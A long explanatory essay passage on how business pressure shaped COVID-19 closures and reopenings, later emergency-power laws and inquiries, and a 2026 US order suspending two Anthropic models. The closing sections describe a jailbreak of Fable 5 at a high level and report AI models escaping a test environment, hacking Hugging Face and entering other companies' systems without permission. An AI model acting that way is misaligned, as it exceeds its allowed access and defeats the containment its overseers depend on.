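In the United States, opinion on closures increasingly followed party loyalty. On 17 April 2020 Trump tweeted calls to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors. In early May the Pew Research Center found that 87% of Democrats worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly, compared with 47% of Republicans. Employers who opposed the closures now had the Republican Party largely on their side, which they had not had in March.

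In Britain the division was mainly inside the governing party. Thirty-four Conservative MPs voted against the November lockdown, and 55 voted against the regional restrictions that followed in December. Both measures passed easily because Labour voted for the first and abstained on the second. But a prime minister who needs the opposition's help to close businesses will hesitate to close them again.

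The burdens of lockdown were also unequal, but financial hardship does not appear to be the main reason distancing declined. Petherick and colleagues found that poor countries complied less than rich ones from the beginning, but their compliance did not fall faster. Compliance also followed a similar trend among employed and unemployed people.

Unequal treatment angered firms more visibly. When France closed its bookshops for a second time at the end of October 2020, booksellers complained that supermarkets could still sell books. The government responded by making supermarkets close their book aisles, and the bookshops stayed closed for another four weeks.

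### Lobbying to reopen

Employers' associations began pressing for reopening dates while the first wave was still at its height. On 8 April 2020 the Confindustria branches of Lombardy, Veneto, Piedmont and Emilia-Romagna published a joint call for a plan to reopen. In an almost textbook appeal to structural power, they pointed out that their four regions produced 45% of Italy's GDP and warned that the country risked shutting off its own engine.

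Two days later Conte extended the lockdown to 3 May, allowing only a few businesses such as bookshops and children's clothes shops to open earlier. The employers had not got what they asked for. However, factories and building sites were the first to reopen after the extension, on 4 May, while most shops and restaurants waited another two weeks. By 4 May daily deaths had fallen from almost 1,000 at the end of March to about 200. The employers' pressure may have influenced which businesses reopened first, but the fall in deaths better explains why any reopened that week.

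British pubs lobbied to relax the rule that people should stay two metres apart, because few had the space to follow it and still make money. The trade association UKHospitality said its members could earn about 30% of their normal revenue at two metres and 60% to 75% at one. On 23 June Johnson announced that one metre would be enough where two was impractical, provided people took other precautions.

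The lobbyist George McGregor called officials and ministers "incredibly receptive to the needs of business", according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pandemic proves opportunity for industry power grab*. A lobbyist has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports him, since pubs reopened on 4 July, before most pupils had gone back to school. Hello Rayo's *Covid Inquiry* reported that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later found the government had relaxed its rules that day despite advice that doing so was highly risky.

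In August, five months after closing restaurants, the government paid part of the bill for people who ate in them from Monday to Wednesday. The Inquiry found that ministers had devised this scheme, Eat Out to Help Out, without any scientific advice, according to the BBC.

Several American governors asked business leaders to advise them on reopening. In April Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, appointed a commission of 16 business figures who had personally given his campaigns more than $330,000 since 2008. The Mississippi Free Press calculated from campaign records that the total exceeded $760,000 when donations from their companies, colleagues and associated political committees were included. The chairman, Joe Sanderson, ran one of the country's largest poultry companies and had given $173,083. The commission met in private and included no health professionals or owners of small family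 businesses.

Reeves let restaurants resume indoor service at up to half capacity from 11 May, although the state had reported its largest daily number of new cases ten days earlier. He did not make the commission's meetings or advice public, so the newspaper could not tell whether the commission had influenced him. Because he chose donors as advisers, he may have wanted to reopen regardless of their advice.

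A seat on such a body did not guarantee that a company could reopen. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed a task force that included Disney's executive chairman, Bob Iger, as well as other executives and union leaders. Disney wanted to reopen Disneyland, but state rules kept the park closed, and Iger left the task force at the start of October 2020. The park reopened at the end of April 2021, more than a year after it had closed. Disney's larger resort in Florida, where the governor was keen to reopen, had been admitting visitors since July 2020.

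Some of the protests against lockdown had help from well-funded organisations. On 15 April 2020 thousands of people drove to Michigan's capital, Lansing, and blocked its streets with their cars. The Michigan Conservative Coalition organised the protest. The Michigan Freedom Fund, a group with close ties to the wealthy DeVos family, promoted it on Facebook but said it had spent only $250 doing so. National groups such as FreedomWorks gave protesters elsewhere advice and publicity.

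This support made the protests larger or at least more visible, but it doesn't show that business was behind them. Many protesters were owners or workers who had lost their income. Americans for Prosperity, industrialist Charles Koch's main political group, wanted businesses to reopen but declined to back the protests. The protests failed to get a quick result in Michigan, where Whitmer kept her stay-at-home order until 1 June.

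### The second round

When infections rose again in the autumn of 2020, many governments acted more slowly than in March or imposed narrower closures, even though they knew far more about the virus and had already used their powers once.

On 21 September the British government's scientific advisers recommended a short national lockdown, known as a circuit breaker. Ministers instead made pubs close at 10 p.m. and introduced the regional tiers that Burnham fought them over. The second national lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice. In March, by contrast, ministers had gone from advising people to avoid pubs to imposing a full lockdown in a week.

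The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, and might conceivably have prevented it. According to the BBC's account of the findings, Johnson's indecision let the virus spread. Much of the resistance came from inside the government. Sunak, then chancellor, argued against another closure because of its economic cost, so employers had less need to lobby against it themselves.

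The German government and the states agreed on 28 October to close restaurants, bars, cinemas and gyms throughout November. Shops, hairdressers, schools and factories stayed open. The plan was to spare most of the economy by closing leisure venues, and to compensate those venues generously. Infections stopped rising but did not fall much, so the government extended the closures. In mid-December it shut most shops and schools as well.

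In most of Germany, restaurants that were supposed to close for four weeks could not serve customers at their tables again for more than six months. Germany also had a numerical condition for reopening, but such a condition is more predictable for firms than a minister's opinion only if the government can't easily change the number. Officials had treated 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week as the critical level since May 2020. In February 2021, as a more infectious variant spread, federal and state leaders lowered the threshold for reopening shops to 35, then returned it to 50 three weeks later.

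Most American states never ordered a second general closure of businesses, even in January 2021, when the country was reporting more than 3,000 deaths a day, well above the peak of the previous spring. New Mexico closed non-essential businesses for two weeks in November 2020, California issued new regional stay-at-home orders in December, and several states, including Michigan, stopped indoor dining. Elsewhere governors mostly relied on masks, capacity limits and advice. Court rulings and legislatures had restricted some governors' powers, but many could still have closed businesses and chose not to.

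The Australian state of Victoria locked down Melbourne for a second time in July 2020. In August it made the rules stricter than in the first lockdown, closing much of manufacturing and limiting how many people could work in abattoirs. Large employers objected publicly and repeatedly, but the state government kept the city locked down for about 16 weeks, until it was recording almost no new cases. Victoria had far fewer deaths than Britain or Germany, but its government had a realistic chance of eliminating the virus and could offer firms the prospect of a lasting reopening.

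### How much business pressure mattered

Distancing declined in every region of the world, in countries with very different employers' organisations and political systems, so lobbying is very unlikely to have been the cause. It's more likely that falling deaths, fatigue and the burden of staying at home changed people's behaviour everywhere, and that employers then found ministers and voters more willing to listen.

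Comparisons within one country isolate the effect of business pressure better, because everyone has the same national rules and similar news. In Italy, Tassinari and colleagues, whose data include the first reopening, found that even the loudest employer campaign was associated with only slightly looser regional rules. Private lobbying of the national government could have had a larger effect.

Disney had much the same interest in reopening its parks in California and Florida, and ample resources in both states, but the parks reopened more than nine months apart. The governors' politics mattered more than Disney's pressure. Reopening decisions also depended more on domestic politics than closures had, since governments copied one another when tightening rules but not when relaxing them.

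The strongest evidence for business influence is that governments kept factories open in the second round of lockdowns. Italy had closed non-essential factories in March 2020, but left them open in November when it closed shops and restaurants in the worst-affected regions. Germany and Britain also kept factories open. Lower fear can't fully explain Italy's change, because deaths there were rising towards the level of the spring. But factories had adopted masks and distancing by then, and officials had better evidence that the virus spread easily in crowded indoor venues, so they might have made the same choice on health grounds alone.

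Business pressure therefore probably had less effect on whether governments reopened than on the order and terms of reopening. The pubs got a one-metre distancing rule instead of two metres, and Italian factories reopened two weeks before the shops. In the autumn, concern for the economy helped to delay closures in Britain, but much of it came from ministers who would have worried about the cost of another lockdown without pressure from employers.

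### China's exit

China kept its zero-COVID policy for almost three years. It aimed to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns, including one of about two months in Shanghai in 2022. The policy had no end date, and no parliament or court could realistically have ended it. Many large factories kept running during lockdowns by having their workers live on site.

By November 2022 the policy was failing to contain the virus, as the more infectious Omicron variant caused record numbers of cases. Workers had fled Foxconn's giant iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, and others later fought with security guards. After a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Urumqi on 24 November, protesters in several cities demanded an end to lockdowns, and a few called for President Xi Jinping to resign. The economy grew by only 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%.

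On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, had warned the leadership in a letter that the controls threatened China's place in global supply chains, and that the letter had helped persuade officials. Within a few weeks, the protests, the cost of testing and the spread of Omicron had all given the government reason to lift the restrictions, so nobody outside the leadership can say which of them was decisive.

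China reopened just before deaths rose, whereas European governments had mostly reopened after deaths fell. Officials reported almost 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, compared with little more than 5,000 in the previous three years, and the true number was probably much higher. Because the restrictions had no end date, the authorities had no deadline for preparing to reopen. In November 2022 only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose of vaccine.

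## Laws, inquiries and public judgement since 2020

Closing businesses once could make it easier for a government to do so again, because officials now know which laws work, how to list essential industries and how to pay idle workers. Another closure could also be harder to impose if legislators take the powers away or voters decide that the earlier closures were a mistake. In the United States, legislators have made a long closure harder to impose. Elsewhere, governments still have most of the legal powers, but it is less certain that the public would accept their use.

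### American limits on emergency powers

During the pandemic, legislators in all 50 states proposed bills to curb public health powers. Kaiser Health News found that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening those powers by September 2021, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). In the latest count, reported in NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026), the Network for Public Health Law found that more than half of the states had changed state or local health powers by June 2026. At least 15 laws in 11 states, including Alabama, Virginia and Louisiana, restrict the declaration of a public health emergency.

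These counts don't show how many governors could no longer order restaurants to close. The network, which campaigns against the new limits, counts changes affecting quarantine, masks and vaccination as well as business closures. Temple University's LawAtlas database *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies* also includes laws that strengthen health officials' powers.

The details of the laws matter more to businesses than the number of laws. In Kansas, a county may issue a less strict order than the governor's, and the county's order then applies there. No other state allowed this as of May 2022, according to LawAtlas (2022). Restaurant owners who fail to persuade the governor can now ask any of the state's 105 counties for a less strict order.

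In 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's COVID-19 emergency declaration, but the state's highest court ruled that the governor could veto that decision. Opponents of a closure therefore needed a two-thirds majority in the legislature to stop it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless a majority of the legislature votes to extend it.

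Florida's 2021 law deals most directly with business. It creates a presumption that businesses should stay open, and a governor who closes them in an emergency must give specific reasons and reassess the decision regularly. Emergency orders by cities and counties expire after seven days, and local politicians can extend them to 42 days at most.

The Pennsylvania and Florida rules would have allowed a governor to close businesses in March 2020 but made it much harder to keep them closed into the summer. James Hodge, a public health lawyer at Arizona State University, told NPR he was "fine with" the added accountability. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, fears that many officials will be prevented from acting. Some officials have also become reluctant to use the powers they still have, after threats and harassment over COVID-19.

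Legislators in at least eight states considered further bills on public health authority in 2025, many of which would reduce it, according to ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

### Countries that kept or extended their powers

Japan's government has more power than it had in 2020. It introduced fines for businesses in 2021 and set up an infectious disease agency in 2023 within the Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister. In 2024 parliament allowed ministers to instruct local governments in emergencies that no existing law covers. This reduces the scope for disputes like the one between Tokyo and the national government over which businesses to close.

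The Australian state of Victoria rewrote its law on pandemic powers in December 2021, soon after Melbourne's sixth lockdown. The premier can now declare a pandemic for up to four weeks and then extend the declaration by up to three months at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. The health minister now issues the orders, instead of an unelected chief health officer. The change extended the powers and made it clearer to voters who was responsible for the orders.

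In Britain, the Public Health Act that ministers used to close pubs is still in force. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that Parliament should normally approve wide-ranging emergency regulations in advance, and that if ministers have to act before Parliament does, the regulations should usually expire within two months. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), ministers called sunset clauses useful but said the right procedure would be a matter for the government of the day. They also promised that by March 2027 they would review the Civil Contingencies Act, the emergency law not used in 2020.

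New Zealand's government has been similarly slow to change the law. Its royal commission recommended that parliament pass a pandemic law in ordinary times rather than during a crisis. Lynch (2026), in *Government response to Covid19 investigation*, reports that ministers decided in July to review the existing Health Act instead, starting in the 2028 financial year or later. Health officials think the current Act does not cover every measure a future pandemic might need, so the review could add powers as well as safeguards. Ministers will also have to publish, within five working days, the key advice behind decisions that affect people's rights, a change that may come sooner. This would give employers something to challenge while a closure is still in force.

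Internationally, governments now feel they have to distance themselves from lockdowns. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted in May 2025 states that it gives the WHO secretariat no authority to require them.

### What the inquiries concluded

Official inquiries in Britain, New Zealand and Australia all defended the early restrictions. They mainly criticised governments for acting late, keeping some measures too long or knowing too little about the harm the restrictions caused.

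The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response "too little, too late" and rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. It concludes that they should have locked down a week earlier, which would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. But the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, a retired judge, said it did not advocate lockdowns. If the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the order to stay at home might have been shorter or even unnecessary, so on this view the delay was bad for businesses as well as patients.

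The 23,000 figure matches a 2021 estimate by Knock and colleagues, including Neil Ferguson. Their model estimated 48,600 deaths in England's first wave, and 25,600 if lockdown had begun a week earlier. The second number plausibly ranged from 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown would have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. The inquiry does attribute the number to modelling, but its summary leaves out the range.

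A more fundamental objection is that infections may already have been falling. UnHerd cites the statistician Simon Wood, who worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections in England were declining before each of the three national lockdowns. Daily hospital deaths in England peaked on 8 April 2020. If people died about three weeks after infection, infections would have peaked around 18 March, five days before Johnson announced the lockdown. The result depends heavily on the assumed delay, and Knock and colleagues, who also used other data, found that only the lockdown reliably made the epidemic shrink. Even if Wood is right, the decline would have followed the government's advice of 16 March to avoid pubs, so it would not show that people acted unprompted.

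Ministers had even less evidence about the economic cost. The Treasury never estimated the cost in jobs or output of having a lockdown or of not having one, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said too little was known about the virus and people's behaviour. In September 2020, a briefing paper advised Sunak to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker, which it called "catastrophic", but did not examine the economic damage from letting infections rise. The next month Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

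In June 2020 officials discussed setting up an economic counterpart to the government's scientific advisory group, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. British ministers therefore overrode businesses in March and sided with them in September without a serious estimate of the cost of either decision. The inquiry's report on the economic response, which should cover furlough and business support, is due in the first half of 2027, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026).

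In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned finds that most government decisions from February 2021 to October 2022 were appropriate, but that the government adapted too slowly to new variants. Auckland's last lockdown restricted residents for 107 days, longer than the director-general of health had recommended. *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response* (Gabel, 2026) puts the excess at four days and 1News (2026) puts it at six, so officials supported nearly all of the lockdown by either count.

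The commission found weaknesses in the economic advice too. Cabinet papers described economic and social effects mostly in general terms, according to interest.co.nz. Lynch reports that about half of the NZ$60 billion response fund went to more than 800 programmes not directly related to the pandemic. The fund's total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of compensating closed firms.

Politics affected what the commission examined. The parties that formed a government in 2023 added this second phase. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, complained that its dates left out decisions made while one of those parties, New Zealand First, was in coalition with Labour. But Jacinda Ardern and her former finance minister accepted the findings, which were less hostile than he had feared.

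Australia's inquiry, which reported in October 2024, could not judge decisions that states had made alone, including most orders to close businesses. It praised leaders' "courageous decisions" early in the pandemic and concluded that without them deaths would have been several times higher, according to *Review of Covid response finds Australians unlikely to accept lockdowns again* (Crowley, 2024). It was more critical of later failures, finding that delays in buying vaccines cost the economy A$31 billion and that more than A$210 billion of federal stimulus contributed to inflation, according to CathNews, which summarises a report in *The Age*. Businesses that had welcomed the support in 2020 later faced higher prices and interest rates.

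### Whether lockdowns saved many lives

The inquiries accepted that lockdowns saved lives, but researchers' estimates of how many differ enormously. In June 2020 Flaxman and colleagues, many of them from Ferguson's team, estimated in *Nature* that restrictions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May. They used deaths to work out how many people each patient had infected, a number called R, and assumed that R changed when governments introduced new measures. In simplified form:

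R = R at the start × exp(−(a₁ × measure 1 + a₂ × measure 2 + …))

Each measure counts as 0 before it begins and 1 afterwards, and the values of a, which represent the measures' effects, are those that best fit the deaths. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown reduced R, the average number of people each patient infects, by 81%. That would have cut an R of 3.5 to about 0.7, low enough for the epidemic to shrink.

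The model had no separate term for fear. If people stayed at home because of the news from Italy, that effect was counted as part of the government measure introduced at about the same time. Like the forecast of 510,000 British deaths, the 3.1 million figure is also based on the assumption that people would not have become more careful on their own. R fell in Sweden without a lockdown, and the model could fit this only with a much larger effect for Sweden's last measure, a ban on public events, than for similar bans elsewhere. Soltesz and colleagues made this criticism in *Nature* in December 2020, and argued that the data were not enough to separate the effects of measures introduced so close together.

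The economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke reached almost the opposite conclusion in January 2022. They searched more than 18,000 papers and combined the results of 24 that compared death rates in places with different rules. They estimated that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths in Europe and the United States by 0.2%. Fox Business discussed the result with owners of small firms in *COVID lockdown study shows government used pandemic as 'excuse' to 'overreach' authority*. Joseph Tota, who runs a chain of self-service beer restaurants, wanted new controls to prevent another shutdown.

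The 0.2% was a weighted average that depended heavily on one study. The three published a revised version as a book in 2023, which raised the estimate to 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths prevented in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. They defined a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so a mask mandate could count as one.

Flaxman objected that they had excluded every study based on models of how diseases spread. He argued that the remaining studies could miss the delay between infection and death and the greater benefit of acting early. They excluded these models because such models tend to assume the effect they are meant to measure. That is a fair description of the 3.1 million estimate, but excluding all the models also removed the studies best able to account for timing.

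In August 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a review of more than 300 studies on social distancing. Most found that restrictions reduced transmission, and stricter measures such as stay-at-home orders seemed to work best. But nearly all the studies were observational, and no government had used just one measure at a time, so the research can't show how many more lives were saved by closing factories as well as shops and restaurants. The review also did not weigh the benefits against the economic and social harm.

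These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. The Royal Society looked mainly at infections, Flaxman and colleagues compared restrictions with no response at all, and Herby and colleagues compared compulsory measures with advice. The last comparison is the most relevant to a closed business because it estimates how much the order added to the effect of people's own caution.

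Even a small addition can matter in an epidemic. Goolsbee and Syverson found that stay-at-home orders reduced visits to businesses by about 7%. Suppose an order cut transmission by the same proportion. After ten rounds of infection, or about seven weeks, the number of new infections would be:

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

There would be roughly half as many new infections as without the order. Shop visits are only a rough guide to transmission, and people might relax as infections fell, which would shrink the benefit. But the example shows how orders could have saved many lives even if they changed behaviour only slightly. It also shows why timing matters, since an order issued after infections have peaked can prevent far fewer of them. Many American and European orders came late.

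The results for Europe and the United States also don't apply to New Zealand, where an early lockdown and closed borders eliminated the virus for long periods. COVID-19 has caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths there since 2020, in a population of about five million, most of them after vaccines were available.

Restrictions and voluntary caution together probably saved a very large number of lives in 2020. The legal orders alone probably saved far fewer than the estimated 3.1 million, but reduced deaths by more than 3.2% in places that acted early.

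### The argument of *In Covid's Wake*

The most prominent academic criticism of the closures is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They argue that governments abandoned their own pandemic plans, ignored the costs of closure and treated reasonable critics as dangerous. They place much of the blame on universities, journalists and health officials, who they say should have kept the debate open.

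There is good evidence for the first claim. As Joppke also points out, reports by the World Health Organization and Johns Hopkins University in 2019 had been sceptical even of milder measures such as border closures. The British inquiry's findings about the Treasury support the second. On the third, Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, privately called in October 2020 for a "devastating published takedown" of the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the vulnerable and letting everyone else resume normal life. In Germany, according to Joppke, leaked minutes show that government scientists repeatedly suggested easing restrictions and that politicians ignored them.

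Macedo and Lee's evidence that the closures failed is weaker. They compare American states and find that Democratic ones, which generally kept restrictions longer, had no clear advantage in COVID-19 deaths until vaccines arrived. Critics reply that the virus reached crowded Democratic cities such as New York before anyone had issued an order, and that the old plans dealt mainly with influenza. The lack of strong evidence in 2019 that closures would work also did not show that they would fail.

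A 2023 study in *The Lancet* by Bollyky and colleagues partly supports each side. It adjusted for differences between states, such as age and existing illness. States with more mandates had fewer infections, but mandates were not clearly linked to deaths. Vaccination was associated with fewer deaths. States with more restrictions did not have noticeably lower economic output, although restaurant closures were associated with lower employment.

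Critics of lockdown have gained more influence over American institutions than over the scientific debate. Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2025. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, told NPR that many health commissioners now come from outside traditional public health. A governor who wanted to close businesses again might get no support from them.

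### What people think now

Most Americans don't regard the restrictions as excessive. In a Pew Research Center survey from October 2024, published in February 2025, 44% said the restrictions on public activity in their area had been about right, and 18% said there should have been more. Another 38% said there should have been fewer, a view far more common among Republicans than Democrats. The question covered all restrictions, so it doesn't show how many people now think it was wrong to close businesses.

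Opposition can matter without reaching a majority. The party most hostile to closures controlled the legislatures that passed the laws in Kansas and Florida, and a large minority that refuses to comply can undermine an order. Australia's inquiry concluded that the public's early cooperation was "unlikely to be repeated in a future public health emergency", Deccan Herald reports. A 2024 survey it cited found that a third of Australians thought the government had gone too far. In New Zealand, about 3,000 people occupied the grounds of parliament for 23 days in early 2022, and the royal commission found that some people had lost all faith in government.

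Much of this anger was about vaccine mandates and long restrictions, so it may not extend to a short closure at the start of a new emergency. People answering these surveys are also remembering a danger that has passed. Officials have misjudged the public's tolerance before, as the British government did in early March 2020.

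## Government powers to suspend an AI system in 2026

Governments closed pubs and factories in 2020 under laws written to deal with disease, so they need a different power to stop an AI system. In June 2026 the US government used its export rules to take two AI models out of general use worldwide for 18 days.

An AI suspension is a government order that temporarily halts the training, release or operation of some or all advanced AI systems. It could apply to one model, everything one company makes, all training of frontier models (the most capable ones), or all use of AI. If a government stops a model already in use, the company loses sales the same day and its customers lose a tool they may depend on. If it stops only training, the process of building a new model from data, the company can keep selling its existing products, but its new models are delayed.

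A suspension can last until a set date, until the company meets a condition, or until officials decide to lift it, while a ban is meant to be permanent.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems.

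Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic kept both models running.

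The order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. In a letter obtained by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model (Bloomberg, in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement, which applied "until further notice".

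The letter covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, but did not forbid Americans to use the models. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on social media. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then reluctantly issued the order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, and said it had told the government several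 times about the planned release without hearing any objection.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how one flaw could be exploited. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

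Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity company and read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. The government's case is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that, when pressed, he said another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments. He also said no other department had reviewed the order, because the law did not require it.

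Some observers suspected that the June export order was retaliation for an earlier dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. White House officials said the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the export order, so it doesn't establish why Lutnick acted, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

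### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

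Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the same law lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

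Neither clearly covers an office worker in Canada who types a question into a model running on an American server. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

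Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might have made, that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model may amount to handing over the technology. The laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument strained, because export rules let foreigners in the United States have finished software even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone mount a cyberattack. But he doubted that this could justify cutting off all foreign users.

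No court decided whether the suspension was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suspension ended in less time than it took to get even Wisconsin's fast ruling on its lockdown, so the government still has an untested power that may not be lawful.

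### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

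In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for releasing future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it refuses harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for their research.

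In late June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI may have feared an order like Lutnick's, but it was also preparing for a voluntary review scheme that President Trump had announced on 2 June. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that scheme.

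### How it compares with a closure order

Lutnick's order was a clearer override than most of the closures of 2020. Anthropic's customers still wanted its product, unlike many restaurants' customers in spring 2020, and the company had refused to withdraw it a few hours before the order. The order therefore accounts for nearly all of the company's losses.

In other ways the episode resembled the COVID-19 lockdowns. Officials asked before they ordered, as British ministers did with Greater Manchester. They relied on an existing law, and the company obeyed while protesting that the order was wrong. The 26 June exemptions covered organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, much as the American lists of 2020 exempted essential businesses.

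The lockdown rules were public and applied to every business of a given kind, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to one company, Anthropic, while its competitors kept trading. This also made the order easy to enforce, because only one company had to comply, while governors had needed the compliance of thousands of bar owners.

It also makes the industry less likely to mount a united defence. Amazon set off the dispute even though it owned part of Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Anthropic tried to win the industry's support by warning that the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt nearly all new frontier model releases.

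Unlike the English lockdown rules, the order had no review date. Nobody had died, and the government acted on a demonstration of what the model might help someone do. Anthropic did not mention compensation in its two statements on the order.

Much of the disruption fell on people outside the United States, who had no vote there. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

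Business influence did not prevent the order, but it may have shortened it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If he was right, the industry's structural power influenced the government. Anthropic also had reasons to settle, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

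The suspension also applied only to the use of two models. Anthropic could still train new ones, though barring some of its researchers from its best models may have slowed that work.

### Proposals for a new power

In mid-July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered other companies' systems without permission. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, calls these incidents "warning shots".

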